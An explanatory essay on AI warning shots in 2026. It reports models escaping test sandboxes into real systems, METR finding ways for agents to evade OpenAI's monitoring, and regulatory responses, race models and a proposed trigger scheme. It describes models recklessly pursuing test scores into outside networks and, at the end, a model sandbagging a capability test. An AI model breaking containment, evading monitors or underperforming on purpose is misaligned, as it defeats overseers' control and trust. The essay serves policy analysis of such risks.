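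In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, in addition to one that Britain's AI Security Institute had reported. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their models in August and September.

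These were warning shots, meaning visible incidents short of catastrophe that might move people to act. The companies' capability thresholds gave limited guidance because they describe what a model could do, and these incidents involved things models had already done.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after its breach, likewise concluded that the models had been pursuing a test score and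 had no longer-term scheme.

That is somewhat reassuring about the models' motives, but less so about their supervision. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes a problem in OpenAI's training that lasted for months and came to light only after the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported on a three-week test of the system OpenAI had used in July to watch its internal agents. The researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Both companies named this kind of training as a source of the trouble.

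OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. Anthropic announced around the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both also made lasting changes. OpenAI's new tools are meant to alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. OpenAI later extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

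The automatic pause is perhaps the most useful of these changes, because it stops the model even if no manager acts. Previously, someone had to notice a problem and decide it was serious enough to stop the model. How well the system works still depends on what it detects, and METR's results are a reason to have outsiders test it repeatedly.

Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards. He welcomed the pauses but wanted companies to slow down in a predictable way that others could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions". Serious preventive controls still seemed to him to be missing. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours.

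On 12 September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026). The same day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry should slow down to give risk prevention time to keep up with capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, Parekh reports. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had objected to the idea two days earlier.

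### How long the authorities took

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as the disclosures were coming out. In October its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

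On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that might open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, moved at a similar pace. It opened an inquiry in the summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

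| Who | Response | When it became public | Delay after Anthropic's first disclosure on 30 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Paused some training for two weeks | August | About a month at most |
| **Anthropic** | Paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Around 1 September | About a month, though the pause began earlier |
| **European Commission** | Requested information | 14 October | 76 days |
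| **FTC** | Subpoenaed both companies | Mid-October | About 11 weeks, though the inquiry began earlier |
| **European Commission** | Formal investigation | Not opened by 6 December | More than four months |

None of these authorities had promised to act by a particular date, so it's hard to call them late, and investigators need time to establish what happened. But an investigation that opens five months after a breach can't contain a model that is loose on the internet, though it can still lead to penalties for the company or change its future behaviour. Only the company or the victim is likely to notice the model in time to contain it.

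The companies had a stronger incentive to respond quickly, or at least to appear to. Both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan describes them as competing to look more attentive to safety without losing customers to a more capable rival. That incentive helped in August, but it could discourage disclosure next time if investors or regulators punish the companies that report the most.

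### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous collection of data. The company wanted better security around the model and better alignment before starting. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

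Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to safety projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The delay didn't affect models that customers already use. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones.

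The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the 42-day pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small probably because other research continues during the delay. Staff can improve their methods in November and December, then train a better model in January than they could have trained earlier.

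Waiting periods have a larger effect in these models because they slow the loop in which each AI system helps build the next. Gould and Bostock ran the same group's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Six-week pretraining delay** | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
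| **14-day wait for every new model** | Full automation of AI research 2 weeks later; nearly all white-collar work 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| **60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland)** | Full automation of AI research 2 months later; nearly all white-collar work 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later |

Both columns come from one model of how AI progress will speed up, so one can't be used to confirm the other. The estimates for waiting periods also assume that companies apply these periods throughout that acceleration. Lifland calls this assumption generous for the longer period and stresses the high uncertainty. Nobody has seen AI automate its own research, so the model can't be checked against a past case. The explanation for the small effects is more persuasive than the exact numbers. Gould and Bostock point out that during a waiting period, researchers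 can use the best AI model already available, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

The delay looks small by the standard Amodei set in September, when he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November he called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both statements can be true, since a six-week delay might lose Anthropic customers while hardly changing when anyone builds a dangerous model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical, comparing the plan to driving slightly slower through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

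Days of postponement are also an incomplete measure. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. Outsiders can easily check whether pretraining starts in January, but they would struggle to tell whether security and alignment have improved enough. The evaluators now working inside the company can judge this better.

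The larger disagreement is over how much time safety requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks getting the risks that low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he favours pausing AI research now and trying to negotiate an international deal. If Lifland is right about how long this would take, no delay that one company could sustain would be enough.

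### Who can compel action now?

Company leaders can still act soonest, because they see the test results first and can stop a training run without asking anybody. But they also bear the losses from stopping, and even before the summer's incidents the two leading companies had each looked outside the company for a solution. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in early June Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

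The European Commission has the broadest formal powers. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, because the models were being tested when they broke out. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption covers such tests, the Commission has little power over a model before its release, which is when the most serious warning signs of 2026 appeared.

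In the United States, the FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices, which could include misleading customers about an AI system's safeguards. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones. The Commerce Department can act through export controls, as it has already done. The AI Futures Project believes the government could already require American companies to slow frontier development with little preparation, though nobody has tested this in court.

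State laws mostly require disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. As enacted, the law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify. The law doesn't let the state block a model. New York passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

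Three proposals in Congress would add the missing power to stop a dangerous model. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in important ways:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
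- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Amodei's proposed principles overlap with much of this. He wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of risk assessment is still so poor. Amodei also opposes weakening developers' existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own.

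None of the three proposals is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

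## Which lessons from famines, volcanoes and epidemics apply to AI?

AI companies and governments can learn a lot from famines, volcanoes and epidemics about how to organise a response to a warning, but much less about how likely an AI catastrophe is or how a competitor will react to a warning.

### What AI shares with the older hazards

Slowing AI development would cost a great deal before anybody could see what it had prevented. By July 2026, roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depended on the AI story, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hotel owners in Mammoth Lakes complained of a similar problem on a much smaller scale, after losing money over a volcanic eruption that never came.

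AI companies have the evidence and the power to stop, but many of the people at risk have no say in the decision, just as Somali farmers had none in 2011.

The clearest signs of AI risk also tend to come late. A model breaking into a real company's computers confirms that supervision has already failed, much as a famine's death rate confirms that aid has already failed.

These similarities are in how organisations behave, so some practical lessons probably apply to AI too: naming the person who decides, arranging the money in advance and attaching an action to each alert level. A regulator can neglect these steps as easily as a donor or a provincial governor.

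### Where the comparison breaks down

Winson and colleagues could compare alert levels with 194 eruptions. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no similar record from which to calculate a false alarm ratio or the probability of disaster implied by a given test score. The cost-loss rule still favours cheap safeguards, but it isn't enough to decide whether to stop a project worth billions.

AI also changes much faster. Armero's geologists could learn from a mudflow in 1845, whereas a test of an AI model may be out of date within months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months in the model. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three. In this scenario,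 which isn't a forecast, an official who waited for the halfway point would have three months left, about the minimum that aid agencies in the Horn of Africa typically needed to start a response.

Unlike the scientists at Pinatubo, AI developers profit from continuing the work whose danger they measure. A closer parallel is Guinea in 2014, where the government stood to lose trade and its health ministry shared data only on confirmed Ebola cases. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* argues that independent bodies should therefore help set AI thresholds and warn people as models approach them.

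Finally, a warning about AI can increase the danger, because a company that hears a competitor's warning may speed up. Raising a volcano's alert level doesn't make it erupt sooner. Governments also worry that their rivals will get ahead if they pause, which isn't a concern for a mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in September 2026 "because the Chinese won't pause".

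### Would a rival believe the warning?

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines this problem using two competing companies. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Both know that a company might exaggerate a danger to make its rival slow down.

The paper calls one result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its past, so it can stay stuck after conditions change. In the model, the companies set their thresholds for acting too high because they fear losing their place in the race, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. To use invented numbers, suppose both companies would be better off acting together at a 10 per cent risk, but neither will act below 40 per cent. If both find good evidence of a 25 per cent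 risk, neither will act.

The other result concerns selective disclosure. Suppose a company runs ten tests, gets three alarming results and shares only those three. Its rival can't tell this from a case in which all ten were alarming. If the rival suspects selective disclosure, it will discount every warning it receives, including honest ones. According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is almost able to verify the evidence itself. A company far ahead of the others would therefore probably be the hardest to believe, even though it is likely to see a new danger first.

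The assumption of private evidence is realistic. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* cites several accounts of frontier developers keeping some safety research internal, though its author is much less sure why. The suspicion is real too. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model while defenders repaired them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the presentation "fear-based marketing" (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*).

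Ding studies a case in which a rival fully believes a warning but may still speed up. Advanced companies find dangerous capabilities more often, so a warning also suggests that the sender is ahead. In Ding's example, 70 per cent of dangerous findings come from advanced companies, and the rival gains by speeding up if it thinks the sender is at least 60 per cent likely to be advanced. If the rival always sped up, so many advanced companies would keep quiet that this likelihood would fall below 60 per cent, and the rival would no longer gain by speeding up. The example therefore settles with the rival speeding up after 61 per cent of warnings. Only 18 per cent of advanced companies with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28 per cent of less advanced companies.

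Warnings can still be worthwhile. Ding shows that if a company also bears the accident risk and gets no outside reward for warning, it will warn only when the protection outweighs the risk from a faster rival. Large rewards for warning can lead companies to warn even when the net effect is harmful.

These models use simple assumptions, and Ding notes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's April announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. There is some evidence that rumours of progress can change a company's schedule. OpenAI has reported that it started a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing about a breakthrough elsewhere.

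### What would an independent monitor change?

A monitor with access to every company's tests could report the reassuring results as well as the alarming ones, which would remove much of the reason for suspicion. It could also pass warnings to defenders confidentially. When Ding adds a confidential channel to the worked example, the rival speeds up after 8 per cent of public warnings instead of 61 per cent, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

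Shared monitoring could also help companies keep an agreement to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two developers, each of which might race in secret. If the risk of disaster is low, no agreement lasts. If it is high enough, both have reason to go slowly no matter how long cheating takes to discover. In between, the agreement holds only if each can detect the other's cheating within a certain time, so faster monitoring would matter most in that range.

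A monitor could do harm by telling rivals how close they are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that states that discover they are nearly level cut safety drastically to win, while those that are far apart compete less. Public information is less risky overall in that model, except when winning brings a decisive advantage. It would therefore make sense for a monitor to report dangers without ranking the rivals.

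Better information also wouldn't remove the incentive to be first. Gan considers a scenario in which three racing companies have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A common limit on how much computing each company devotes to research would lengthen the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 and cut the probability to about 4 per cent. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing on safety, with no limit on speed, would cut it only to 54 per cent. If one company slows alone, its rivals slow too, but by less. The 75 per cent is an assumption, so the comparison between policies matters more than the probabilities themselves.

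On 29 September 2026 Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises one of its terms as "police yourselves". This falls well short of an independent monitor. But Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that participants in a dialogue about that summer's international AI summits broadly agreed on the need for independent evaluation.

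Organizations with no profit at stake can also fail to raise an alarm. In June 2014, WHO staff advised against raising one over Ebola in West Africa because they feared offending governments.

### Would a warning shot lead to action?

Some people expect a visible incident to settle the argument over AI risk. Researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence have published eight criteria for a warning shot that would lead to effective action. The assessments below apply these criteria to the break-ins that developers disclosed in the summer of 2026.

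| Criterion | The 2026 break-ins |
|---|---|
| **It happens** | Yes |
| **It comes early enough to act** | Probably, since developers could still stop training |
| **People feel it** | Weakly, because few outside the industry noticed any effect |
| **It is sudden** | Partly, because disclosures trickled out from July to September |
| **It is unexpected** | Partly, since many researchers had predicted something similar |
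| **People blame AI** | Yes, because the developers themselves identified their models |
| **It turns people against further development** | Partly, among employees and some chief executives |
| **A suitable response is ready** | Partly, in the EU but not in the US Congress |

That is a middling score, and so was the response, which consisted of pauses of a few weeks, requests for information and a voluntary accord. A deadlier event might score worse on some criteria. People still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, so they might never agree that AI had helped to cause a pandemic. Governments might also respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack by buying more AI for defence.

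*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a warning shot alone won't change a winner-takes-all race, because coming second still brings almost nothing. A warning shot could even speed up the race, since a developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's would have a stronger reason to finish first. In the paper's model, a warning shot helps only if it is severe enough that governments change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the damage.

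However, governments don't need a catastrophe to act. The US government moved towards overseeing AI after episodes in which nobody had died. President Trump took office promising to free AI from government constraints, but within a month of the Mythos announcement, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change of approach. On 4 August, days after the first break-ins came to light, officials met the leading companies to discuss government reviews of models before launch.

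Judging by the older hazards, institutions mostly repair the fault that the last disaster exposed. Japan published its alert criteria after Mount Ontake erupted. WHO declared an Ebola emergency much faster in 2026 than in 2014, but detection was as slow as before. An alarming event can also lead a government to speed up. After the Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked Americans in 1957, their government spent far more on science to win the race. An AI warning shot would probably produce some action, quite possibly aimed at the mistake behind it. It is much less likely to produce a limit on the speed of AI development unless somebody has already drafted one.

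### Are the warnings exaggerated?

Some critics think researchers overstate what their experiments show. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a review of 445 AI tests, which found that papers often fail to define their concepts and "make greater claims than the evidence warrants". Orallo, a researcher quoted in the article, objects to people who try one prompt, get a striking answer and announce a discovery. He would rather know how likely the behaviour is and what makes it more likely. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) is similarly critical of research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

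These criticisms are fair for experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. They apply less to the break-ins of 2026, where nobody was trying to get a model into a real company's network. But those incidents are poor evidence of scheming, because investigators found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and found no hidden plan.

Other critics suspect that warnings serve the large companies that issue them. Altman's remark about marketing is one version of this suspicion. Another concerns the talks on 4 August. The government had no plans to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), and smaller developers complained about the secrecy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Their complaint is reasonable, because companies that help to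 write rules in private can shape them to suit themselves, and an audit that a large company could easily absorb might put a start-up out of business.

A self-interested warning can still be true. Anthropic and OpenAI's disclosures in the summer led to subpoenas for both companies, so it is hard to explain the disclosures as marketing. The critics' complaints are mostly reasons to publish the rules, apply them according to capability instead of company size, and have someone outside the companies do the measuring.

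### Exchanging plans before a crisis

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers have concentrated on preventing disasters and have hardly planned how they would respond together if prevention failed. Each company has its own triggers for action. Suppose a model copies itself onto rented computers. The developer may expect the cloud provider to cut the model off, while the provider waits for a legal order and the government assumes the two companies are handling it.

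Mengesha proposes that institutions exchange their plans in advance, in the form "if this happens, we will do that". A public authority would keep a Scenario Response Registry with a library of possible crises. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a dated plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and which resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and run exercises. Filers with good plans could get access to public computing or government contracts. Filers might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

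In experiments on climate cooperation, cooperation collapses when players don't know where a catastrophic threshold lies, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Mengesha thinks this happens because uncertainty about how others will respond makes each player expect less from the group. Knowing what others plan to do could therefore help even if the threshold stays uncertain.

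Armero had no such exchange, and the mudflow came two days before Tolima's officials were to settle how to warn residents.

AI is harder to plan for than most hazards. Nuclear regulators share a standard scale for classifying accidents, but an AI crisis may cross categories, as when a cyberattack disables the safety controls of a biological laboratory. Mengesha also accepts that organisations may file plans they can't or won't carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence. The bond partly addresses this. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and drew some criticism, and a large deposit would have made that choice more expensive.

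Mengesha suggests starting without global agreement, within one country, between two allies or among a few companies, using procedures that others can join later. That seems sensible, although a local registry would do little to address Bessent's worry.

### Preparing without an agreed threshold

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. This could become a reason to do nothing. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block joint action. They want governments to build general response capacity first. (A capability here means something a government can do, not something a model can do.)

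One lesson is that prediction has limits. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and dangers with less than a one-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. A new AI danger could easily fall outside those cutoffs, or be given a probability that is little more than a guess.

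Mengesha and colleagues instead collect varied scenarios of loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. For each scenario, they ask which government capabilities would help, whether officials could deploy them in time without preparation, whether anything could replace them, and what harm they might do. A "no-regret" capability helps in many scenarios and rarely backfires.

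In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every way of setting priorities. Of the 13 capabilities they rated, all but one needed preparation in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could ruin the response. But the full list has 65 capabilities, at most two people rated each of the 13, and they don't rely on the ranking themselves. Their most practical advice, which takes few resources to follow, is to choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis now and check which officials already have working contacts with developers.

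The contrast between Mali and Chad in the 1990–91 drought supports preparing responses in advance, since only Mali had one ready. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that governments could later lose their ability to restrain AI, and that fairly cheap steps now would preserve it.

But capacity doesn't remove the need for a threshold. Donors had money in 2011 but held much of it back until the famine declaration. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't specify triggers, so a government that used it would still need a rule for when to act.

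### A worked indicator for automated AI research

Automated AI research is a good candidate for such a rule because it could shorten the time available for every other response. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and raised serious unresolved safety questions about systems that help build their successors (Axios). The numbers in the following example are invented.

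An outside evaluator visits each frontier developer every three months with 30 small research projects. The evaluator randomly assigns some researchers to use the company's best internal model and others to use only tools from 2024. The indicator is how many times faster the first group finishes, including time spent waiting for computers. If thinking and coding take up half of a project and waiting takes up the rest, AI that makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast only cuts the total time to 55 per cent of the original, a ratio of 1.8.

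**A ratio of 2 triggers Level 1.** Within three days, the evaluator starts monthly testing, the company monitors all internal use of the model, and a review team goes on standby. The reading stays confidential so that it doesn't encourage rivals to speed up.

**Level 2** begins at a ratio of 3. The head of the national AI regulator, or a named deputy, then has ten days to decide whether to impose a 60-day ban on the company using its newest model for capability research. The ban would also cover any rival at Level 2. If nobody decides by the deadline, the ban begins automatically. The company has already deposited $100 million, which pays for the review, and it forfeits the deposit if it disobeys.

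If the regulator decides against a stop, it has a week to publish its reasons, what evidence would change its mind, and how much time would be left when that evidence arrived.

The review team needs two months to prepare. A ratio could pass 2 the day after a quarterly test and go undetected for three months, so level 1 guarantees enough notice only if the ratio takes at least five months to climb from 2 to 3. If it climbs faster, the evaluator should lower level 1 or test more often.

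| Feature | Does it rest on evidence or judgment? |
|---|---|
| **An action attached to each level** | Evidence from a few cases: it helped at Pinatubo, and tours continued at Whakaari without it |
| **A cheap first action** | Evidence from one pilot: early telephone checks in Bangladesh helped cash arrive before the flood peaked |
| **A named decision-maker** | Evidence from failures: responsibility was unclear in Armero and in some aid agencies in 2011 |
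| **Reserved resources** | Evidence from Mali and Bangladesh, but the amount is a judgment |
| **A deadline with an automatic stop** | Judgment: automatic rules have released cash but have rarely had to halt anything so valuable |
| **An outside evaluator** | Judgment, with support from the race models |
| **Published reasons for inaction** | Judgment: nobody has shown that this leads to earlier action |
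| **The ratios of 2 and 3, and the 60 days** | Judgment, with no past events to check them against |

Suppose a company's ratio is 1.8 in March and 2.1 in June, which triggers level 1. Monthly tests then give 2.3, 2.6 and, on 1 September, 3.1. The company objects that the true figure could be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.5. It also argues that it needs the model to solve safety problems before a less careful rival catches up. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which company leaders make this argument while their AI improves beyond anyone's control.

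The regulator accepts the objection and does not order a stop. It publishes a statement that the reading was uncertain and that a second reading above 3 in October would change the decision. The decision may still be wrong, but the statement shows who made it and when it will be reviewed. Legislators can now ask whether waiting a month was justified when the ratio had risen by 0.5 in the previous month.

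The scheme has serious weaknesses. No American regulator has this power yet, so the scheme would need a new law or a contract between developers. A rival with a ratio of 2.8 could use the 60 days to catch up, and a foreign rival could ignore the order. Both would learn from the published statement that the company was ahead. A model capable of doing research might also recognise the test and work slowly, so that the measured ratio looked safe when the true one wasn't.
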